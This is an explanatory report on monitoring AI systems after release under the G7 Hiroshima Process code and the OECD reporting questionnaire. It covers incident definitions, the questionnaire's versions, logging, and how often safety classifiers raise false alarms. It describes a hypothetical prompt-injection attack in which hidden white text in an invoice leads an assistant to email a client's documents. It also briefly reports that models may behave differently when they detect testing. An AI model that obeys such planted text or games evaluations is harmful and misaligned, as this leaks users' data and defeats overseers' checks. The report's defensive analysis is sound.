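# Monitoring AI systems after release under the Hiroshima Process code and reporting framework

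## What the Hiroshima Process is and why monitoring continues after release

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative of the Group of Seven (G7), made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. Its best-known product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under one of the code's 11 actions, developers should keep looking for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after they release a system, and should act on what they find. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, has run a public questionnaire, called the reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they apply the code.

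The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The reporting framework covers more systems. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's definition includes machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A firm with a modest customer-service bot can therefore report too.

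### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

The process began in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, had agreed to launch a working group on generative AI. In their communiqué, the leaders gave the task to their ministers, who were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), another multi-country body.

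By 30 October 2023, the guiding principles and the code of conduct were ready. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both and called on developers to commit to the code. The principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the code gives developers more detailed guidance. The G7 governments described the code as a "living document" that they would revise, and they meant organisations to follow it while governments worked out more lasting rules.

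They also promised, in the code itself, to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations put it into practice. That work fell to Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. As the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) recounts, the G7 asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism, in line with a declaration that ministers had made in Trento that March. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tried it out between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, among them global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and auditing firms. (The word "monitoring" has two uses here, which are easy to confuse. The OECD helps the G7 monitor how organisations apply the code; the organisations monitor their own AI systems.)

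The finished framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and 25 organisations reported in the first round. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a further pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) simplified the form for smaller firms, sorted the questions by the respondent's role and added material on AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. In its press release, the OECD (2026) described the revision as a way to extend the framework beyond large model developers to other developers and to deployers. However, Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications operators, IT services firms and data service providers had already reported under the first version.

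Taking part is voluntary. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse the code. To submit a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles for governments and AI developers. The OECD publishes each report in full and asks for a new one every year. It checks that the answers are complete but does not verify their substance. The heaviest sanction in its participation rules is removal from a public list.

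### Why testing before release is not enough

Monitoring needs to continue after release because the tests developers run beforehand, though often lengthy, can miss problems that appear in use. Staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied monitoring after release in 2025 through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call testing before release valuable but note that it mostly takes place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Models can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

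People also use general-purpose models for tasks that testers didn't think of and in settings they didn't see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system is able to do, so evidence about one configuration may leave important questions open about another. For example, if someone connects an email-drafting model to a mailbox and lets it send messages, a bad draft can reach a customer, and tests of drafting alone would not have measured that risk. Suppliers keep changing their products too, and participants in the NIST workshops described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure they could monitor each new feature before switching it on.

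Attackers, unlike inventive users, respond to defences. They can start on release day, keep going for months, share methods with others and change approach when the provider blocks one, while a testing team works to a deadline with the methods it knows. Attackers can also target more than the model. Rao and colleagues count cloud servers, tools, filters and users' own interactions as parts of the attack surface.

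Some harms escape testing because they are rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a little under a 10% chance of seeing at least one (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). A service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten such answers daily. Other harms are visible only across many uses. If a recruitment tool marks down one group of applicants slightly, each decision may look defensible, and only a comparison of thousands of decisions will reveal the pattern. Scale also matters because many products rely on a few models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

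Bengio and colleagues report that models used in medicine still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, despite strong benchmark scores (results on standardised tests). They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass while a dangerous capability goes unnoticed.

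Better testing could probably close part of the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers simulate real use to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. This spares evaluators some of the work of imagining every failure in advance. Systems that use tools remain the hardest case for the method, since a faithful simulation may have to reconstruct files, accounts or websites that change as the system acts on them. A forecast is also useful only if someone later compares it with what users encountered, which requires monitoring after release. The method can make that monitoring easier by giving developers a better idea of what to look for.

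Even with monitoring after release, developers have good reason to find whatever faults they can beforehand. Bengio and colleagues note that repairing a system in use disrupts the operations that depend on it, and they judge that current measures after release have limited effectiveness.

### Vulnerability, hazard, misuse and incident

The G7 used the words "vulnerability", "incident" and "misuse" in the code without defining them. In ordinary usage, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could cause a failure, whether or not either has happened yet. Misuse is the use of a system for a harmful purpose or against its provider's rules.

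For incidents the OECD has its own definition, which rests on a comparison of more than 30 existing standards, frameworks and laws. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. They list four sorts of harm:

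- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Where such harm has not happened but plausibly could, they speak of an AI hazard. A near miss is a hazard.

An invented example shows how one flaw can pass through all four. A parcel company runs a chatbot that tells customers when their deliveries will arrive. The chatbot can also look up addresses, which it should give only to couriers, but it gives them to anyone who claims to be a courier. This flaw is the vulnerability, and it is present from the first day, although nobody knows about it.

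A customer claims to be a courier as a joke and mistypes the tracking number. The chatbot accepts the claim and searches for the address, but the number matches no parcel and nothing leaks. This near miss is a hazard, though the flaw could arguably count as one even before the joke, because the OECD's definition covers circumstances as well as events. A month later, a thief deliberately misuses the chatbot by making the same claim with tracking numbers collected from photographs that people have posted online. When the chatbot gives out the addresses and the thief steals the parcels, the company has an incident, because customers have lost property and the disclosure may well have broken privacy law too.

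The stages can happen in a different order, and some may never happen. If the company had closed the gap after the joke, the thief's attempt would still have been misuse, but it would not have led to an incident. The chatbot might also have given a stranger's address to an honest customer who mentioned that she used to be a courier, which would be an incident without bad intent. Perset and Aranda allow for both situations, since they count harm from both intentional and unintentional misuse.

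*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, which the OECD does not, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The parcel company would count the joke about the courier as an incident under the paper's definition but not under the OECD's. A company could therefore publish a higher total than another with an identical record simply because it uses a broader definition.

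### Who can see what

The parcel company probably had help building its chatbot. Respondents to the OECD's questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, choose among three main roles. A model developer designs, builds and trains the AI model. An application developer builds a product or service around a model. A deployer puts the product to use in a real setting and typically has "day-to-day operational control" over it. An organisation can hold more than one role, for example by training a model and running its own chatbot on it. In the parcel example, the model comes from an AI laboratory, a software firm has turned it into a customer-service tool, and the parcel company is the deployer.

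Each of them sees a different part of the thefts. The parcel company hears from angry customers and can match their complaints to deliveries. It can also read the chatbot's conversations if it has kept them. But it knows little about how the model works, and it may not know that other firms' chatbots can be tricked in the same way. The software firm knows how the address lookup works and which checks it left out, and it may notice a burst of odd requests if its contract gives it access to the records. It will not learn about the thefts unless its client mentions them.

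How much the laboratory can see depends on where the model runs. If customers reach the model through the laboratory's servers, its staff may be able to spot the same false claim in dozens of unrelated products, which neither of the other two could do. But they see text going in and out, and usually cannot tell what an application does with the text or whether anyone was harmed. If the software firm has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the laboratory may see nothing. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how others use their foundation models unless a deployer monitors that use, or learns of it from its customers, and passes the information on.

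This information is hard to share because records of a system's activity may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its business customers to keep their data private. Even a single organisation may not see all of its own AI use. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned employees who have access to approved AI tools at work but ask some questions through personal accounts on AI services, where the employer has no records to examine.

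## What the code and the questionnaire ask developers to do

The code of conduct's instructions on monitoring after release form Action 2, which consists of a heading and four sentences. The G7 governments wrote that organisations "should" do some of the tasks and only encouraged them to do the rest. Neither wording is binding, because the code is voluntary. The only "must" in the document applies to states, which must respect their human rights obligations. The difference in wording still matters a little, because a company that endorses the code has more to explain if it ignores a "should" than if it passes over an encouragement.

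### Action 2, clause by clause

In the first sentence of Action 2, the G7 sets out the central task, which is that organisations should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment. This is the only point in Action 2 where the G7 plainly tells developers to look for problems themselves. The later sentences mostly concern problems that others have found. The first sentence also includes advice to use AI systems "as intended", which is odd for a developer, whose usual difficulty is that other people use the system in unintended ways. The advice makes more sense for an organisation that runs its own system.

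The heading doesn't quite match the sentence below it. Under the heading, developers identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, but do the same for incidents and patterns of misuse only "where appropriate". This seems the wrong way round, because the qualifier applies to harm that has already happened and not to weaknesses that might cause harm. A charitable explanation is that the maker of a component can always examine its own product for flaws but may never hear about incidents. The heading also refers to "patterns of misuse", while the sentence refers to "misuse", which would include a single case, such as one person using a chatbot to write one threatening letter.

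Under the first sentence, organisations should also take "appropriate action" on what they find through monitoring. A developer might repair a flaw, suspend an account, switch off a feature, warn customers or withdraw the system. The G7 did not list any of these actions or indicate which problems call for which response.

The wording is weaker in the second sentence, where the G7 encourages organisations "to consider, for example, facilitating" the discovery and reporting of flaws by users and other outsiders, perhaps through bounties, contests or prizes. A company that considers a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and decides against it has arguably complied.

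The third sentence encourages developers to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Read literally, this may not cover incidents that engineers discover in their own records. It also doesn't mention vulnerabilities or near misses, which a developer could learn from before anyone was hurt. The G7 did not specify what the documentation should contain.

The same sentence encourages developers to mitigate risks and vulnerabilities together with other stakeholders. The first sentence already says that organisations should act on what they find, so the sensible reading is that developers should fix problems and are encouraged to do so jointly. The heading is an unqualified instruction to identify and mitigate, which counts against reading the third sentence as only encouraging mitigation in general.

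Finally, the G7 says that channels for reporting vulnerabilities "should", where appropriate, be open to a diverse set of stakeholders, but it only encourages developers to consider helping outsiders report problems. A developer therefore need not have a channel, but if it has one, many kinds of people should be able to use it. A reporting form open only to paying customers would fall short, since a researcher or a person harmed by the system may not be a customer.

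### How much the developer decides

The word "appropriate" occurs five times in Action 2, and each time the developer decides what is appropriate. Action 2 also includes the phrase "commensurate to the level of risk", meaning that developers should put in more effort when the risk is greater. For example, a firm whose tool suggests names for paint colours can reasonably read its complaints once a month, while a firm whose tool advises nurses on drug doses probably needs somebody on call at night.

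The G7 supplied no scale of risk, so each developer grades its own system and chooses a level of monitoring to match. A developer that underrates the risk will therefore monitor the system lightly, which makes it unlikely to find evidence that the rating was wrong.

The code's general wording is still defensible, because the same four sentences have to suit both a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users and a research group of six. The G7 also allowed jurisdictions to carry out the actions in their own ways. A detailed rule, such as a daily review of a fixed share of conversations, would be too demanding for some endorsers and too lax for others, and it would raise privacy problems for many of them.

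That argument supports flexibility about how much a developer does, but it is a weaker reason for having no minimum at all. Even a research group of six can publish an email address for reports of flaws and keep a list of the reports it receives, yet Action 2 only encourages both.

Action 2 contains no commitment, but the G7 used firmer language elsewhere in the code. Under Action 1, organisations "commit" to pay attention to certain risks in their testing, and Action 6 includes a "commitment" to have a process for managing vulnerabilities.

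### What Actions 1, 4, 5 and 6 add

Action 1 is mainly about testing, but it applies throughout deployment as well as before it, and the G7 wanted tests at several checkpoints in a system's life. It also contains something that Action 2 lacks, a list of dangers to look for. Among them are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- harm that arises when a system uses tools or controls physical equipment;
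- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy;
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

The G7 drew up this list for people designing tests, but developers could also use it to decide what to monitor. Action 1 also covers traceability, meaning records that let someone trace a system's datasets, processes and decisions to their origin. These records might help an engineer work out why a released model misbehaves, but they would not show what users did with the system because they concern how developers built it.

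Under Action 4, developers should share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. The heading mentions incident reporting, but the examples below it do not list incidents separately. They are evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and the list is not exhaustive. Sharing with public authorities is again "as appropriate", and reports should protect intellectual property.

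Action 5 asks developers to have accountability processes for identifying and dealing with risks, keep their policies up to date and make sure that staff know their duties. Clear responsibility is important because a report of a flaw may sit for weeks in a shared inbox that nobody is assigned to check. The action also asks developers to disclose, where appropriate, their privacy policies on user prompts. These policies are directly relevant to monitoring because a provider that examines how people use its chatbot may end up reading what they typed.

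The vulnerability management process in Action 6 is a routine for receiving, assessing and repairing flaws. Developers should also review their security measures regularly, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and guard against employees who abuse their access. The G7 placed all this under security, so it is unclear whether the process has to cover flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as a recruitment tool's bias against older applicants. A developer could treat such bias as a vulnerability under Action 2 and still leave it out of the Action 6 process.

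### What the G7 left out

The G7 set no deadlines for repairing flaws or for telling customers, authorities or the people affected about them. A developer could repair a serious flaw within days of learning about it or take months, and either might count as "appropriate action".

Severity thresholds are also missing. A threshold would require, for instance, that any incident involving physical injury be reported to senior management, or that a leak affecting more than a certain number of people be reported to a regulator. Without one, one firm can treat an event as minor while another treats the same event as an emergency, and both can claim to have followed the code. Because the G7 left its main terms undefined, the firms may not even agree on whether an incident occurred.

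The code's most practical gap is that it doesn't mention logs, the records of what went into a system, what came out and who had access, or say how long to keep them. If a customer complains in June that an assistant gave dangerous advice in April, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days can no longer reconstruct what happened, even though it complied with the code by deleting them. Privacy is a good reason to delete conversations early, so the right retention period isn't obvious, but the G7 gave developers no guidance on choosing one.

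These omissions are less surprising because the code was a stopgap, and deadlines and thresholds usually belong in the more lasting rules that governments had yet to write. The OECD had to do much of the work of making the code specific by turning it into questions that an organisation could answer.

### From open boxes to tick-boxes

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, consisted almost entirely of open questions. Nine of its questions related to monitoring after release, and only one of those, on whether the organisation used incident reports to help identify risks, had a yes-or-no answer.

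Several of the other questions combined different subjects. In question 1e the OECD asked about risk metrics, who could report vulnerabilities and incidents, and rewards for reporting, with a single box for the answer. If a respondent wrote only about metrics, a reader could not tell whether the company lacked a reward programme or had left it out of the answer. In question 1f the OECD asked about reports from third parties, which it had already partly covered in 1e.

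Open questions also let respondents choose how much to write. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the reply to question 1b, on how the company identifies risks, directs readers to sections of the company's website, including one on monitoring after deployment. Those sections may give more detail than a reply typed into a form would. But the company can change its website at any time, and someone comparing 20 reports has to leave this one to find the details.

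According to the OECD, organisations that took part in the first round asked for clearer guidance, simpler formats and modules for particular roles. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, and relies heavily on tick-boxes. The table compares the parts on monitoring and response with the corresponding parts of the previous version.

| Subject | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
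|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse | 1b: open question | 2: 18 boxes, including "other" |
| Learning from incident reports | 1d: yes or no | 2B: free text on how the organisation uses them |
| Receiving reports from outsiders | Parts of 1e and 1f: open | 3, 3A and 3B: boxes for who has access, free text on how the organisation decides |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | Part of 1e: open | 4 and 4A: seven kinds of incentive, then links or details |
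| Managing vulnerabilities | 2g(iii): open | 12: 11 practices to tick; related boxes in 11 |
| Monitoring and responding after release | 2h: open, covering the whole life of the system | 13: four boxes; also the "operate and monitor" row in 7 |
| Controls on AI agents | No question | 14 and 14A; also boxes in 2 and 13 |
| Recording incidents | 4d: open | 23 and 23A: yes or no, then free text |
| Sharing information | 4e and 4f: open | 3, 3C and 3D: boxes, then free text on what the organisation shares |

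The clearest gain in the new version is that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explain in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), the first analysis of reports under that version, that the mixture of boxes and free text shows this number as well as how organisations carry out the practice. Under version 1, a company that didn't mention a bug bounty might still have had one. An empty box next to "bug bounty" is better evidence that the company has none, although a hurried respondent can miss a box too.

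Version 2.0 also adds questions about AI agents, which version 1 did not have. The OECD now asks whether an organisation develops or deploys agents and, if so, which controls it applies, from limits on the tools an agent can use to human approval of sensitive actions. Based on the answers, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) found that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks agents bring. The open answers of 2025 would not have allowed a reliable count.

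The OECD sorted the questions by role so that each organisation could concentrate on what is relevant to it, which helps small deployers. In question 11, on cybersecurity, these deployers can tick a box to state that a contract leaves the work to their model or infrastructure provider.

The OECD recommends questions 3, 4 and 12, on reporting channels, incentives and vulnerability management, for model developers and application developers, while deployers may answer them "where relevant". This is strange, because a deployer is often the first to hear that something has gone wrong, as the parcel company was. The deployer is also best placed to say whether customers have anywhere to send a complaint about a chatbot.

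The main drawback of the tick boxes in the 2026 questionnaire is the loss of free description. Ticking a box takes a second, and respondents can see from a list of respectable practices what a good answer looks like. When a company mentioned root-cause analysis unprompted in 2025, a reader could at least infer that somebody there knew the term. A ticked box in 2026 is weaker evidence of that because the OECD supplied the wording.

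Version 2.0 combines tick-box questions with questions that call for an explanation. In 2B, respondents must explain how incident reports lead to new risk assessments and corrective action, which is a much better question than the old yes-or-no one. They also describe their overall risk management, including what events trigger a review (7A), and how they keep incident records (23A).

In question 2, the OECD asks about practices "both before and after deployment" together, so a tick beside internal red teaming (simulated attacks by the organisation's own staff), for example, doesn't show whether the attacks continued once the system was on sale. Only three of the 18 boxes clearly involve the kind of evidence that real use produces: vulnerability reports, incident reports and automated monitoring.

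The OECD also dropped version 1's direct question about whether organisations report incident-related information publicly. The nearest equivalent in version 2.0 is a box marked "publicly" under question 3C, which covers "relevant information" in general. An organisation that publishes research papers on risk but has never disclosed an incident could truthfully tick this box, and readers might notice the difference only from its free-text answer to 3D.

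### Question 13

Question 13 is the closest to Action 2. In it, the OECD asks what practices an organisation uses after deployment to monitor and respond to vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. This wording is almost identical to the code's central task, but the form lists only four options for answering.

The questionnaire asks how an organisation monitors its systems after deployment and offers four boxes to tick. Ticking the first means that the organisation conducts post-deployment monitoring, which almost repeats the question. This could cover anything from a team of analysts working in shifts to one intern checking a dashboard once a week. The second combines analysing the root causes of problems with applying the lessons, although many organisations do only the analysis. The third is more specific and covers emergency controls for agents, such as the ability to interrupt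 a sequence of actions or withdraw an agent's permissions. The fourth is "other".

Most of the important questions in version 2.0 have a follow-up that calls for a description, but question 13 does not. A respondent can write something under "other", name a tool in the field for tools and metrics, or use the optional comment box at the end of the section, but none of these is required. In version 1, the corresponding question, 2h, had only an empty text box, so a respondent had to answer in its own words.

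In the Word version of the form, question 13 is the only one of the 31 numbered questions with no compulsory part. The OECD marks compulsory questions with an asterisk, which question 13 lacks, unlike questions 12 and 14. Questions 7 and 11 also lack an asterisk, but their follow-ups have one, so a respondent can't skip those subjects entirely.

The OECD may have left question 13 optional by oversight, or it may have had a practical reason. The question has no box for "none" or "not applicable", whereas question 12 has a "not applicable" box and question 14A has one for controls that an organisation has not yet introduced. If question 13 were compulsory, an organisation that did nothing after release would have to tick something untrue or explain itself under "other". Adding the missing box would have been better, because it is useful for readers to know that an organisation does not monitor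 after release, and a blank answer does not make that clear.

The Word version cannot settle what respondents have to do, because the online form may mark different questions as compulsory. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the Word file as an aid for colleagues preparing answers together and requires official answers to be submitted through the online form. The OECD also tells participants that they must answer every question, so a blank question 13 should not be accepted, although the marking in the Word file suggests that it could be. Even if the online form requires an answer, ticking only the first box would probably be enough.

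### One flaw, followed through version 2.0

In a hypothetical example of what the form can capture, a small software firm sells an assistant that reads and files invoices and emails copies when an accountant asks. The firm built the assistant on a model licensed from an AI laboratory, so the firm is an application developer.

In March a university researcher opens a trial account, fills it with imaginary clients and uploads an invoice with a hidden instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction, which an accountant would not notice, is to send the client's recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant processes all the text on the page and sends the documents. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

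So far nobody has come to harm, so the researcher's finding is a vulnerability. She writes to the firm's security address. An engineer reproduces the attack the next morning, and the firm turns off the email function. Two days later it restores the function but requires the accountant to approve any recipient the assistant has not written to before. The engineer then searches the logs and finds an incident, in which a real invoice from February used the same trick to extract 11 documents from a customer's files. The firm informs the customer, the laboratory and the data protection authority, and thanks the researcher on its website.

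In July the firm fills in the questionnaire. For question 2 it ticks "vulnerability reports" and "incident reports", and perhaps the box for identifying risks specific to agents, because its assistant uses tools. Question 2B is its best opportunity to describe the hidden invoice, since the OECD asks there how incident reports lead to corrective action. But the question is about the organisation's general method, so the firm could answer it well without mentioning the invoice, by writing that the security team reviews every report and updates the risk register.

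For question 3, the firm states that it receives and shares reports. In 3A it marks its channel as always open to researchers, in 3B it gives the address, and in 3C and 3D it explains that it passes technical details to its supplier and to the authorities. It pays no bounties, so for question 4 it ticks recognition. If it had promised not to sue researchers who test in good faith, it could also have ticked the box for a disclosure programme with safe harbour.

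In question 7, the firm lists its logs and alerts in the row for systems in operation. Under question 11, the OECD gives prompt injection as an example of what organisations might include in their threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker could strike). The firm can truthfully tick that box in July even if it did no such modelling until the researcher wrote in March.

The firm has carried out seven of the 11 practices in question 12. It received and tracked a report, investigated it, developed a repair, tested the repair, searched for similar flaws, reported to an authority and credited the finder. It ticks the first three boxes of question 13, counting the shutdown of the email function as an emergency control. For question 14, it confirms that its product is an agent with limits on its actions, human approval and logging. For question 23, it states that it documents its response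 to incidents, and in 23A it describes its ticketing system. It may also give the threshold at which an incident goes to senior management, which the OECD makes optional.

Suppose a second firm has the same product and the same flaw. It also receives a report in March, but the message stays in a queue until October, and by then attackers have taken documents from 60 customers. The firm eventually investigates, repairs the flaw, searches for similar ones, tells the authorities and thanks the researcher. When it fills in the questionnaire, it can truthfully tick the same boxes as the first firm.

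No field on the form would require the two firms to give different answers. The OECD does not ask how many reports an organisation received, how many incidents occurred, how serious they were or how long the repairs took. Question 2 has a box for organisations that use standard metrics, such as frequency and severity scores, but a firm can report that it uses them without giving the results. Elsewhere, respondents can give the size of their organisation and, in an optional field, estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance.

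A firm can give figures in the free-text answers, but it has reasons not to. Its answers will be published under its name, and the OECD tells participants to leave out confidential information. If the first firm disclosed its February incident while the second gave only general descriptions, the first would look like the more dangerous supplier.

There are also fair objections to making such figures compulsory. Organisations define incidents differently, and a firm that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so ranking firms by raw totals could penalise those that monitor better. These objections apply less to the time between a report and the repair, which depends much less on what a firm calls an incident. The first firm would have entered three days and the second about seven months. The OECD would still need to define when that period starts.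 Otherwise a firm could count from the day an engineer first opened the message, which in the second firm's case was in October.

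## How developers monitor and log the use of released systems

In the invoice example, the engineer found the February theft by searching the firm's logs. Monitoring after release depends on records like these and on a way to find the few that matter among millions.

Developers monitor for more than misuse. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is open to attack and misuse, whether it complies with laws and policies, and how it affects society. One record can serve several of these purposes. For example, a record of a chatbot taking 40 seconds to give a confused customer a wrong answer could help both the engineers who run the servers and whoever is responsible for accuracy. Security took up a larger share of the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed than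 of their workshops, where participants had more to say about how people interact with AI.

### What a provider records

When a parcel company's chatbot sends a customer's question to a model on a developer's servers, the developer can record the exchange. *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for businesses that build on its models, describes "abuse monitoring logs" that may contain the prompt, the response and information derived from them, such as the results of automated checks. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. However, it lists no retention for abuse monitoring when customers use its tools to transcribe or translate audio.

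Providers also store data to make a product work, such as by letting customers continue earlier conversations. OpenAI calls this data application state, and for some features it keeps the data until the customer deletes it. A conversation can therefore remain stored after the abuse log that covered it has been deleted.

Logging the text alone is often not enough. To reproduce a bad answer, an engineer also needs to know which version of the model produced it, what standing instructions the model had and which documents the system had looked up. An investigator will want the account, the time and perhaps the network address. These details make the record more useful, but they also mean that a leak would reveal more.

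The relevant records are rarely in one place. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to log activity across distributed infrastructure, where different machines or companies run different parts of a system. In the invoice case, the laboratory's log would contain the text its model processed, including the hidden instruction, while the software firm's log would show that the assistant had opened 11 documents and sent an email. Connecting the two logs requires a shared reference number or at least synchronized clocks.

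### Automated classifiers

Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so providers start with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories or score how likely it is to belong to one. A classifier may be a list of suspicious phrases, a small model trained on examples or a large language model with written instructions. Some run before the user sees an answer and can block it, while others run afterwards and only flag the exchange for review.

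Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that intervene in real time. The two products are the same model, but Fable, which is generally available, has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When one of these classifiers triggers, an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

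Anthropic's early data, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* from the AI newsletter Interconnects, showed no such fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions. Fallbacks could still occur in almost one session in 20, which is surely far more than the share of users planning an attack. Interconnects found the filters quite sensitive, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, said they were overeager and prioritized avoiding misses over precision.

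That may be a reasonable choice when a false alarm does little harm, such as when a biology student gets an answer from an older model. If the same classifier closed accounts or alerted the police, Anthropic would need a far stricter threshold.

Different detectors also flag different messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares two ways of detecting users' mistreatment of an AI assistant in real conversations, a list of words and phrases and a moderation classifier. The list flagged 2.12% of users' messages and the classifier 3.65%. Only the list detected attempts to override the assistant's instructions, because such messages can be polite and contain no toxic content for a classifier to detect.

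Developers can also run classifiers on the model's answers rather than on users' messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes this for detecting responses that might harm people psychologically. This approach focuses on the model's behaviour and makes less use of what people have confided. It is better suited to harm that the model causes than to misuse, where the evidence is often in the request. The paper also warns against treating a detection as evidence that a particular user was harmed.

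### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, involves misuse. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones each day.

| Stage | Misuse | Ordinary conversations |
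|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Left after a second check | about 86 | about 100 |

Only about one alert in 106 is real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take almost 1,700 hours to review, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. They would probably also get used to clicking "no problem" and could miss a real alert.

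So the service adds a second check, perhaps a larger model that reads the entire conversation, not just the suspicious message. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain. Four people can review those in a day, and nearly half are real misuse.

The second check also means more missed cases. The detector missed five of the day's 100 cases, and the second check throws out another nine or ten, so about 14 a day never reach a person, or more than 5,000 a year. If the service loosened the detector to catch 99% of misuse, and it then wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, it would find four more cases a day but raise 90,000 more false alarms.

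These results depend heavily on how rare misuse is. At one case in a million, the same two stages would leave about nine true alerts and 100 false ones. The results also depend on the second check making different mistakes from the detector. If developers trained both on similar examples, a thriller writer's poisoning scene that sets off one will probably set off the other.

Real detectors can do much worse than the invented pair. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, only 8.1% of the messages that the moderation classifier flagged were hostile to the assistant. The share rose to 35% among messages that the word list also flagged. Most of the other messages that both detectors flagged were sexual fiction or role play full of swearing. Requiring both detectors to agree helped a lot, but most of the messages left for a reviewer would still have been false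 alarms.

### Samples, reviewers and missed cases

Missed cases are harder to study than false alarms because they aren't in any review queue. Developers can look for them by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, which works for common faults. If an assistant gets 2% of refund questions wrong, a sample of 500 refund questions should contain about ten errors.

Sampling unflagged conversations hardly works for rare misuse. In the example, the detector's five misses are spread among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one. Auditing the second check takes much less reading, because its nine or ten mistakes are among roughly 9,900 discarded alerts, and reading 1,000 of those should turn up about one. To test the detector itself, developers can plant imitation misuse and count how much of it gets through, though this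 only measures performance on the kinds of misuse they thought to imitate.

Synthetic data can also reduce how much of users' conversations other people read. Developers usually validate a classifier by having people read what it flagged, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends using synthetic conversations and outside datasets so that this doesn't become routine. But the scores may not carry over to real traffic. If eight in ten test conversations with a score of 0.8 are harmful, the proportion on the live service may be quite different, and someone may eventually have to read some real conversations to find out.

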